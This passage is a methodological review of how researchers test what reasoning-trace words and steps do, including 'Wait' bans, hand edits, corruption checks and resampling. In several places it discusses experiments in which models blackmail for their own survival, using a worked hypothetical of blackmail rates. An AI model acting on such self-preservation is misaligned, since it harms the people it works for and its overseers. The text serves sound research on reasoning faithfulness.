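The debate began in early 2025, when Muennighoff and colleagues reported a gain on AIME24 in *s1*. Their procedure blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the gain could come from "Wait" itself or from the extra reasoning that any continuation would bring. Blocking the marker and adding either nothing or a neutral phrase would separate the two explanations.

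*Oops, Wait* suggests that the method works by adding "Wait"s, and that the probability of the right answer jumps once their number passes some internal threshold. The paper does not vary the number of insertions to test this conjecture.

Inserting one "wait" can also make the model write more of them. Ding and colleagues inserted a "wait" into each of 100 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" was about 100 times as high as before. The word may still have been unlikely at any one position, since the starting probabilities may have been tiny. Even so, the measured effect of one inserted "wait" can include the effects of later ones that the model adds itself.

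### Bans that shortened traces at little cost

The best-known ban is NoWait, from Wang, Feng and colleagues' *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). They tested it on models that solve mathematics problems and models that answer questions about images and video. To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and picked out frequent words. The resulting list of 17 includes words typical of reflection, such as "wait", "hmm" and "double-check", as well as ordinary words with many uses, such as "but", "now", "other" and "any". For each model, they banned every token that contained a listed word, except for unreasonable matches they removed by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".

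The experiment ran three large reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B) five times each on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Traces became 13–31% shorter. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons, by up to 6 points, and fell in the other four, by less than 3. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B went from 73.3% to 71.3%, a difference of three answers out of 150 (30 problems, five runs), so the experiment could not detect a small loss.

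Scores on these benchmarks do fall when the model reasons less. QwQ-32B's AIME24 score fell to 46.7% when Wang and colleagues used a prompt meant to make it skip its reasoning and lowered the token limit. The 17 words therefore seem to matter much less to the result than the reasoning around them.

Ding and colleagues banned eight words or phrases, including "wait", "maybe", "but" and "okay", in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, accuracy stayed similar at all five difficulty levels and responses were roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. In their main results, accuracy on this benchmark fell from 79.2% to 77.7%. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each of six mathematics benchmarks, falling on four and rising on two.

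Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a narrower ban in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. A self-affirmation reflection is a passage that rechecks earlier work only to confirm it. They had a language model label these passages in traces for 500 mathematics problems, and noticed that their first words tended to have lower probabilities than the first words of other reflections. They therefore banned "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold, so the model could still write the word when its probability was close to 1.

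With a threshold of 0.7, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept its average accuracy of 88.2% over four mathematics benchmarks and wrote 11.1% less text. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 92.1%, with 9.1% less text. A threshold of 0.9 also blocks many of the more confident "wait"s, and average accuracy fell by about 1 point in most of the five models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of some necessary reflections, which would fit the idea that a confident "wait" is more often useful. But they tried five thresholds per model and the scores did not change smoothly between them, so some of these differences are probably noise.

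### Bans that lowered accuracy

In *Oops, Wait*, banning words associated with wrong answers led to larger losses in two of the same models. The table compares the paper's results with some of the others.

| Study | Model | Banned words | Benchmarks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 17 words, including "wait", "but" and "now" | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Ding and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8 words or phrases, including "wait" and "but" | MATH-500 | 79.2% → 77.7% |
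| Liu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "wait" where its probability is below 0.7 | Four mathematics sets | 88.2% → 88.2% |
| *Oops, Wait* | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in", "if" | AIME24, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 | 81.0% → 77.3% |
| *Oops, Wait* | QwQ-32B | "this", "if", "in", "the", "alternatively" | AIME24, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 | 74.7% → 70.1% |
| *Oops, Wait* | s1.1-32B | "alternatively", "wait", "given", "if", "in" | AIME24, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 | 70.2% → 71.2% |

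The list of words banned for QwQ-32B includes "the" but not "wait". Banning "the" could disturb a model's writing in many ways, so QwQ-32B's loss of 4.6 points is weak evidence about reflection.

The same experiment includes a rough control for that kind of damage. Banning the words associated with right answers, such as "therefore", "let" and "first", lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 0.8 points, while banning the words associated with wrong answers lowered it by 3.7 points. This suggests that "wait", "alternatively" and "but" help that model somewhat, although the lists may also differ in how often the model needs their words. In s1.1-32B, which learned from only about 1,000 example traces, banning the words associated with right answers raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Either that model uses those words badly or the averages can move several points by chance.

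Wang and colleagues' ban also lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The losses were small on AMC 2023, more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The three models learned to reason this way, whereas Qwen3-32B learned through reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces the model's successful answers. On this account, a distilled model depends on the form of the traces it imitated. However, Qwen3-32B is also larger than the other three, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Ding and colleagues' model is both smaller and distilled, yet a similar ban lowered its score by less than 2 points on either year's AIME.

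The effect also depends on the task. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, NoWait shortened the traces of the model Kimi-VL by 60% and lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%.

### Why an unchanged score is ambiguous

When a ban leaves accuracy unchanged, the model may have taken the same step using other words. Liu and colleagues resampled from a point where a model had written "Wait, let me double-check". One new continuation began "Let me double-check", and in another the model wrote that it would think the problem through again to make sure there was no mistake. A ban on "wait" would allow both. Wang and colleagues describe an algebra problem on which Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and checked its solution under NoWait. It did this once, whereas the original trace derived essentially the same algebra five times.

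These bans are therefore good evidence that several models don't need particular words, but weak evidence about whether they need to check their work. To test that, a researcher would need to count the checks, however worded, in traces written with and without the ban, and show that the ban reduced them.

A ban can also remove helpful and useless uses of a word together, so that the effects cancel out. This might happen with "wait", which *Oops, Wait* divides into uses before and after a jump in the probability of the correct answer. To find the jump, the researchers cut each trace at successive points, asked the model for an answer and tracked the probability of the correct one. They place the jump where the average over the next four points exceeds the average over the previous four by the most. Banning the later "wait"s, which mostly recheck a finished solution, should mainly shorten the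 trace, but banning the earlier ones might prevent a correction.

In s1.1-32B, only 1.6% of the early "wait"s preceded a rise of nearly 100 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used fewer early "wait"s in its successful traces, and each was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points. These figures do not show that the word caused the rise, because the labels "before" and "after" partly depend on the outcome: they are defined by a jump that had not happened when the model wrote the early "wait".

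Limits on output length can also hide the harm a ban does to accuracy. Ding and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the unmodified model averaged 7,410 on AIME24, so many responses were probably cut off. Their ban reduced the share of failures due to excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%. It may have lost some correct answers by preventing useful checks while gaining others by letting the model finish within the limit. Liu and colleagues tested the same model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Banning "wait" at thresholds of 0.3 and above lowered its AIME24 score from 31.7% to between 26.7% and 28.3%. The two bans also differ in other ways, but these losses are consistent with a ban reducing accuracy more when the model has room to finish without it.

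### Spontaneous shifts and a forced second look

In the largest study of the question, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) combined observation with intervention. They collected more than a million traces to find out whether "Aha!" moments, in which a model seems to realise its mistake and change course, improve its answers. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model with reinforcement learning and sampled from them throughout training, at four temperatures. All three models did MATH-500, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, also attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid.

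A trace counted as containing a reasoning shift only if it had both a cue, such as "wait" or "actually", and a real change of plan. GPT-4o labelled the traces, and its labels matched those of the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test traces. Shifts appeared in 6.31% of traces. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one.

Much of that gap comes from pooling different tasks. The model hardly ever solved a Rush Hour puzzle, but it shifted in 14.3% of its attempts at them, compared with 2.6% of its attempts at mathematics. Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of all its shifted traces. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. The difference shrank to 8.3 percentage points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem at the same temperature. On crosswords, the same comparison gave a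 slightly positive estimate that was compatible with zero.

They also looked for the ideal case, in which the model had consistently failed a problem and seldom shifted on it earlier in training, but traces with a shift now did better than average on it. Fewer than 2% of samples met this definition. Shifts also did not become reliably helpful later in training, or in traces where the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

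The intervention gave a different result. After the model's first attempt at each problem, the researchers queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In the smallest model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a reported gain of 8.41 points. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. On a subset of the mathematics data, the larger Qwen model gained 5.97 points, but the Llama model lost 4.19.

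The gain also varied within mathematics, from 15.4 points in the fifth of traces with the highest entropy to 5.8 points in the rest. The high-entropy traces started from a much lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. A regression that controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was correct showed no clear link between entropy and success on the second pass, though a smaller experiment at one temperature did.

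### How both results can hold

Spontaneous reconsideration can be correlated with wrong answers even if reconsidering helps, because models may reconsider mostly when their reasoning is already going badly. Suppose 30% of traces take a wrong turn early on. Without reconsidering, the model gets 10% of these right and 80% of the others. Reconsidering raises those figures to 20% and 85%. If the model reconsiders in 20% of the traces that took a wrong turn and in 2% of the others, the traces where it reconsiders are right 32% of the time, and the rest 62%. Yet forcing it to reconsider in every trace would give an overall accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 59% if it never reconsidered.

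Comparing traces of the same problem does not remove this bias, and the prompts may add to it. The crossword prompt instructed the model to begin with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if one of its checks failed, so the cue was supposed to follow a failure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "generally harmful" to accuracy and also describe them as symptoms of unstable inference. The data fit the second description better, because a symptom can predict failure without contributing to it.

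The spontaneous shift and the forced pass are also different events. A spontaneous shift happens partway through an attempt, at a point that depends on the model's sampling, and uses some of the remaining space. The forced pass comes after a complete attempt and applies to every problem, including those the model would never have reconsidered. Mid-trace changes of plan could therefore cause harm even if a second pass helps.

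The low rate of shifts may not carry over to models that write long traces. The mathematics prompt set a hard limit of 750 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests, even the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model averaged about 5,500 tokens on the same benchmark, which leaves far more room for such shifts.

### A control for the second pass

The 8.41-point gain is the effect of the whole second pass, not of the word "Wait" or the request to reconsider alone. Drawing another answer at random cannot explain the gain, because a fresh attempt with the same chance of success would on average turn as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. But the second pass also gives the model more text to work with and another chance to finish within the limit or put its answer in the required format. The cue also includes a request to think step by step, which may help even if the model doesn't reconsider its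 first answer.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did try three other wordings, one beginning "Hold on", one "Actually" and one "Wait". The relation between entropy and success was similar for all three, which is evidence against a special role for "Wait". But each of them says or suggests that the first attempt was wrong and asks for another look, so none can serve as a control for the request itself.

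A suitable control would give the same problems a second pass with the same settings and token limit, but replace the cue with neutral text of equal length, such as a restatement of the answer format. The effect of asking the model to reconsider is then

accuracy(second pass with cue) − accuracy(second pass with neutral text).

If the neutral version also gained about 8 points, the benefit would come from the second pass itself. If it gained nothing, the benefit would come from the request to reconsider, and a third version that kept only "Let's think this through step by step" could show which part of the request mattered. The same control would help explain Llama's loss of 4.19 points, which could mean either that the cue leads the model to abandon right answers or that any second pass makes its answers worse.

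## Editing the trace by hand and letting the model continue

Banning or inserting "Wait" tests the effect of one word. To test whether an answer depends on a whole step of the reasoning, a researcher can change the step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four edits on a model with 175 billion parameters, and most experiments of this kind use variants of them.

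### Truncation, corruption, paraphrase and filler

The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged only four sentences. To truncate a trace, they cut it off after a given sentence and asked the model for its answer. To corrupt one, they had a second model rewrite a sentence to include a mistake, and the original model then rewrote the rest of the trace. For the paraphrase test, a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the trace before the original model finished it. For the filler test, they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

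Truncation and corruption test whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning. The filler edit tests whether a trace helps only because more tokens give the network more computation, and paraphrase tests whether the particular wording carries hidden information. Filler did not raise accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it. Under truncation, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. The eight tests ranked in almost the same order under corruption.

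Multiple-choice questions can hide an edit's influence. One AQuA question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The test therefore recorded a changed answer, but it would have recorded no effect if the model had chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.

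### Asking for the answer or letting the model continue

After editing a step, the experimenter can leave the rest of the trace in place and ask for the answer, or delete everything after the edit and make the model continue. If q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the original steps and s′ₖ is the edited one, asking for the answer at once measures

P(answer | q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, sₙ),

while continuing measures

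P(answer | q, s₁, …, s′ₖ),

averaged over whatever the model writes next.

If researchers edit a step and immediately ask for the answer, the later steps are still the ones the model wrote after the original version. If the edit changes "3 apples" to "7 apples", the later steps still use 3. Those steps are mediators, so holding them fixed hides any effect that passes through them. Letting the model continue from the edit allows the later steps to change too, which is closer to what people usually mean when they claim that a step drives an answer. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue after corrupting or paraphrasing the trace, but asked for the answer immediately after truncating it or replacing it with filler.

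### Traces that state the answer at the end

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that asking for the answer at once can be very misleading when the trace ends by stating it. The experiment used worked solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds, corrupted one third by changing numbers and swapping operations, and gave the whole solution to Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 97% to 21%, which seems to show that the final steps matter most.

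Garcia then removed only the answer line. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a loss of 4 points instead of 76, so most of the original loss had come from tampering with the stated answer. The exact size of the remaining loss is uncertain, because it is the net result of 18 problems that got worse and 6 that got better, out of 300. This uncertainty is much too small to affect the conclusion.

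A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps lowered the score by 5 points when the answer line was correct and by 38 points when it was wrong. The steps therefore influenced the model's answer, but mostly when the answer line conflicted with them. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

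Larger models were much less likely to follow a wrong answer line. When correct steps led up to a wrong stated answer, Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer on 63% of problems, three models with 7 billion parameters did so on 98–100%, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so on 1%. Some of the highest figures come from a version of the test with a stronger wrong ending, so they are not fully comparable with the 1%. On the ordinary version, the rate still fell steeply with size, from 59% for Qwen 2.5-7B to 6% for the 14B model and 1% for the 32B model.

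Despite these results, the smaller models may still have used the steps. When Garcia let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own traces, stopping it after each step to ask for an answer, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full trace, so it needed the steps to reach its answers. Yet when Garcia put a wrong answer line at the end of traces the model had written itself, it gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. Corrupting a finished trace measures how a model reads it, which can differ from how the model used the same steps while writing them.

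Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' protocol, but it differs from their 2023 corruption test, in which the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the original answer line. Lanham and colleagues also chose not to paraphrase whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and the model would repeat it. Garcia's criticism is strongest against studies that corrupt a step and keep the rest of the trace.

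### Three checks for corruption studies

One of three checks Garcia proposes is to measure how often the model answers correctly from the question alone. If it does equally well without the trace, an unchanged answer after corruption doesn't show whether the model relied on the trace. Qwen 2.5-3B passed this check on GSM8K, with 97% accuracy when it had the solution and 6% when it did not. It did not clearly pass on a set of 60 synthetic problems, with 18% and 8%, so Garcia treats its results on that set as descriptive only.

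Another check is to record where the answer appears in the trace. The synthetic problems define their quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third on these problems lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%. On GSM8K, the same model was most sensitive to corruption of the last third.

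The remaining check is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. An experimenter who edits only the end of GSM8K solutions will find a large effect but can't tell whether an important step or the answer line produced it. Garcia also recommends repeating all the corruptions with the answer line removed. If the most sensitive position changes, the original result depended on where the answer was.

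### Ignoring, correcting or following an error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) collected 7,691 traces in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer in at least three steps. They introduced an error into a step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through. To avoid the answer line, they then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there.

In one of their examples, a step reads "She buys 3 more apples" and gives a total of 8. The edited version has her buy 7, for a total of 12. The model may ignore the error and write that she has 8 apples. It may correct the error by noting that the problem mentions 3 apples, not 7. Or it may follow the error and write that she now has 12.

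The researchers applied the procedure to GSM8K, to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Another language model sorted most of the 21,238 continuations into the three outcomes:

| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Error ignored | Error corrected | Error followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
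| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because the distinction between ignoring and correcting an error depends heavily on the labelling model's instructions. The 40.9% is still probably somewhat too high, because human annotators found that some BIG-Bench Hard answers scored as wrong were correct.

With this procedure, early edits did more damage than late ones. The model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the trace and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through. Garcia found the opposite on GSM8K when the answer line was present. The two experiments used different models and edits, but the difference in procedure would explain the reversal. An early error has more later steps to affect when the model has to continue the trace. If the model instead reads a finished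 solution, later steps can override an early error, and an error at the end may replace the answer itself.

### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

Gemma followed more errors on benchmarks where it was less accurate, but Jia and Mu also used different edits on different benchmarks. They changed numbers and operations on GSM8K, and text on the other two, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the correct one. Gemma might have followed fewer errors on GSM8K because wrong numbers mislead it less than wrong claims do.

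They therefore filled in the missing combinations. They ran textual edits on GSM8K, and numerical edits on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. The model followed the error this often:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Textual | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The model followed errors more often on the harder task, by 61 points for numerical edits and 12 for textual ones. On GSM8K, the type of edit made little difference, so the low rate there was not due to wrong numbers being easy to resist.

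On multistep arithmetic, however, the type of edit made a difference of 46 points. Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their regression explains, and the type of edit for 0.8%. These percentages understate how much the type of edit matters on the arithmetic task, because the analysis adds the factors one after another and credits any variation that two factors share to the one added earlier. In most of the data, difficulty and type of edit are correlated. Numerical edits were not especially effective on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, about logical expressions and counting objects, where the model followed 16–19% of them. Wrong numbers seem to do the most damage on hard arithmetic tasks.

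The comparison within MMLU is better controlled, because the format and the set of edits stay the same across subjects. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where it usually answers correctly, and 53.7% in global facts.

The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed 12.4% of errors on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. It was much weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces. That model followed 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of errors on the same three benchmarks, even though its ordinary accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was only 20.2%. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to routinely check its own work.

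This model could instead have taken the correct answer from its reasoning, if the reasoning remained in the prefix. For this model, the researchers edited only the solution written after the reasoning. In Garcia's test, the same model followed a wrong answer line on 98% of GSM8K problems, so its resistance to a wrong step may not extend to a wrong stated answer.

### Why difficulty matters for other studies

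Lanham and colleagues had already tested the effect of difficulty in 2023. They gave models addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and compared the answers with and without a trace. The trace changed the answer less often on easier problems and in larger models. This suggests that the trace's effect depends on how hard a problem is for a particular model.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead varied difficulty by giving four small models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Models are trained on far less text in Yoruba than in English and recall fewer facts in Yoruba. On questions that mostly require knowledge, replacing one word of the trace with its opposite shifted the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Questions about mathematics and logic showed no comparable trend. The researchers conclude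 that models depend more on their written reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the two groups of answers may differ in other ways.

They also found that, within a single language, low-confidence answers depended on the trace no more than other answers did. A researcher therefore cannot assume that an answer depends more on the trace just because the model was unsure of the answer.

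Difficulty can therefore change the size of a real effect, as well as being a confounder. Randomising the edit removes the confounding, but the average effect still depends on the mix of problems. By Jia and Mu's figures for numerical edits, the average rate of following errors would be 10% on a test set that is nine-tenths GSM8K and one-tenth multistep arithmetic, and 34% on an even split. Neither average describes the model's behaviour on either kind of problem. A study that finds a phrase has no effect on easy problems has little bearing on hard ones, and a large effect on hard problems may disappear on easy ones.

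### Text the model would not have written

Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model spontaneously writes a sentence like "The answer is clearly B (Golgi apparatus)" in the middle of sound reasoning about mitochondria. Inserting one is an off-policy edit, meaning that it uses text the model would not plausibly have written at that point. They defend such edits as a stand-in for real situations in which a model works with text it did not write, such as a faulty tool's output or another model's reasoning. This is a good reason to study them, but a model may respond differently to inserted text than to similar text it generated itself.

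In their tests on blackmail and whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues found that hand-written sentences changed behaviour far less than replacements the model generated from the same point. The model often ignored or quickly overwrote the hand-written sentences. A small effect from a hand edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea in the sentence has little effect when the model writes it itself.

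### Repaired errors and unused steps

When an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have needed the edited step, or it may have needed the step and corrected the error. Jia and Mu try to separate these cases by distinguishing ignored errors from corrected ones, but a model can also correct an error without mentioning it. If it recalculates the number of apples and writes 8, the text looks the same as if it had ignored the edit.

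When a model recovers from an edit to its trace, the recovery can make the trace longer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine reasoning models at five points and sampled eight continuations from each edited version. The edits ranged from paraphrases to random characters, unrelated Wikipedia passages and invented mathematical facts. In most cases, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. But some edits with irrelevant or misleading text made the traces more than 200% longer, an effect that recording only the answers would have missed.

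This robustness may be limited to problems that are easy for the models. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so that any failure would be due to the edit. Models depend more on their traces when problems are hard for them, so the same edits could do more harm on problems that the models solve only some of the time.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a simpler design. It inserts an arithmetic error such as "3+4=6" at the very beginning of the trace, then scores the rest of the trace and the final answer separately. This can reveal when a model carries the error through its written reasoning but still answers correctly. In that case, either the model corrected the error outside the visible steps or the answer never depended on those steps.

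### Whether models notice the edits

A model that recognises an edit might change its behaviour for that reason alone. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They edited half of the traces, warned the models that this might have happened, and asked whether it had. The models usually did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, and often not significantly so. They often failed to notice that the second half of a trace had been deleted. In early tests without the warning, detection was no better than chance.

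The models also did no better on their own traces than on other models' traces, so they do not seem to recognise their own style of reasoning. When Napa and colleagues told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5–89.5% of the time on general knowledge questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time.

This is fairly reassuring for experiments that make subtle edits to solutions of exam questions, but less so for experiments on decisions such as blackmail. Napa and colleagues cite earlier informal tests in which models seldom flagged edits, but were more likely to notice those that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Removing a sentence about survival and inserting one about cooperation is that sort of edit. The leading proprietary models may also be better at detecting edits,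 but their developers do not let outsiders insert text into the trace, so Napa and colleagues could not test them.

An edit can also disturb a model that never mentions it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with a random word, such as "scarf", while 19 open models were writing answers to simple factual questions. In all 19, the tokens that followed a replacement were on average less predictable to the model than those in an untouched answer. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been replaced. Some models remarked on the odd word but explained it as a typo or a joke of their own. Cetoli's edits were much cruder than a rewritten step, and they altered answers, not reasoning traces. The results still show that a researcher cannot assume an edit is harmless because the model did not comment on it.

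### What a control edit adds

A control edit leaves the relevant content alone, so it measures what happens when someone interferes with the trace at all. The effect of the content is then

P(B | edit) − P(B | control edit),

where B is the behaviour and both versions start from the same original prefixes.

Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of continuations from a prefix that ends with "I must survive". The rate falls to 35% when another model replaces that sentence with one about helping with the handover, and to 50% when the other model rewords the sentence but keeps the idea of survival. Only 15 of the 25 points can then be attributed to the change of idea. The other 10 might be due to the disturbance from editing the trace, or to the loss of those exact words. A second control, which rewords an unrelated sentence nearby, would help distinguish these explanations. If the rate stays at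 60%, disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation and the exact words probably matter.

A neutral control is hard to find. Paraphrase is the obvious choice, and it hardly affected accuracy in the 2023 experiments. But it lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' tests, even though they had compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. The paraphrased traces were followed by fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which the researchers consider important for recovering from errors. This is consistent with the idea that a hesitant style helps the model catch mistakes, although paraphrasing changes much else too. It was also a larger edit than the others they tested, because it rewrote the whole trace up to that point rather than a single step. Resck and colleagues found that paraphrases changed the answer twice as often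 as planted mistakes did. They concluded that their paraphrases had substantially altered the reasoning, and counted them as another form of corruption.

Even a short placeholder can have a large effect. In some of Garcia's tests, the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the answer line. Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign, and its accuracy was 6%. With "The calculation above gives the result." as the placeholder, its accuracy was 27%. An experimenter who tried only one placeholder could mistake its effect for the effect of removing the answer. Using several different controls, written by the same person or model as the edit under test, reduces this risk.

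A control edit would also help in interpreting Jia and Mu's difficulty results. They kept only traces that had reached the right answer. On hard problems some of those answers were partly luck, and any edit that changes the rest of the reasoning gives the model another chance to fail. Gemma's ordinary error rates on the three benchmarks were 13.5%, 25.2% and 42.1%, so even harmless edits might produce more wrong answers on the harder benchmarks.

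This cannot be the whole explanation. Llama gave wrong answers after 62.8% of the edits on MMLU and 65.5% of those on BIG-Bench Hard, above its ordinary error rates of 59.2% and 59.9%, even though the test included only questions it had previously answered correctly. Continuations that went wrong also repeated more of the injected words than continuations unaffected by the error. But all seven types of edit that Jia and Mu used introduced a mistake, so their results cannot separate the effect of the mistake from that of the disturbance. Harmless edits of the same length at the same points would show how much of the difference between easy and hard problems comes from the mistakes.

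## Resampling the trace from a chosen sentence

A model may not treat text that an experimenter writes into its trace like text it wrote itself. Resampling avoids this problem. The researcher cuts a trace just before a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest many times, and compares the continuations that contain the sentence with those that do not. All the continuations start from the same prefix, so they share any earlier slip or change of plan.

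### Why sampling works like randomisation

In a clinical trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the groups differ only by chance. When a language model writes, random sampling plays the role of the coin toss. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe this as a causal model in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. In their model, the network's state depends only on the text so far, and the sampler picks each token using random noise independent of the text and of the noise at every other position.

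Let s be the prefix, X the next sentence and A the final answer. X depends on s and on the noise U₁ that the sampler uses for that sentence. A depends on s, on X and on the noise U₂ that it uses afterwards, so A = g(s, X, U₂) for some function g. Then

P(A = a | s, X = x) = P(g(s, x, U₂) = a | s, X = x) = P(g(s, x, U₂) = a) = P(A = a | s, do(X = x)).

The middle step holds because, with the prefix fixed, knowing that the model wrote x gives information about U₁ but not about U₂. The rollouts in which the model itself wrote x therefore show what would happen if someone inserted x at that point.

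A researcher can estimate this probability by sampling from s and keeping the rollouts that begin with x, or by adding x to the prefix and sampling from there. The second method uses every rollout, which helps if the model writes that exact sentence only once in a hundred samples. The comparison group still has to be sampled from s, at a temperature above zero.

Resampling many times from one prefix gives a reliable result for that prefix only. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a single trace on a geometry problem. At one point the model suggested that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. Later it suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A general claim about such sentences needs an average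 over many prefixes that are typical of the traces the claim is about.

Resampling also does not show what would have happened in a particular rollout. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If a researcher changes "blue" to "purple" and resamples, the model may go on to thank the user for asking. If the sampler reuses its original noise, the model instead writes that purple is the colour of lavender. Only the version with the original noise is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) also stresses this distinction. The "counterfactual importance" of a sentence, as researchers use the term, is strictly the effect of an intervention. Generating a true counterfactual requires an assumption about how the sampler turns noise into tokens, whereas resampling does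 not.

### Classes of sentences

Researchers are seldom interested in one exact sentence. They want to know what expressions of doubt do, or statements about survival. For a class C of sentences,

P(A | s, X ∈ C) = Σ P(X = x | s, X ∈ C) · P(A | s, do(X = x)),

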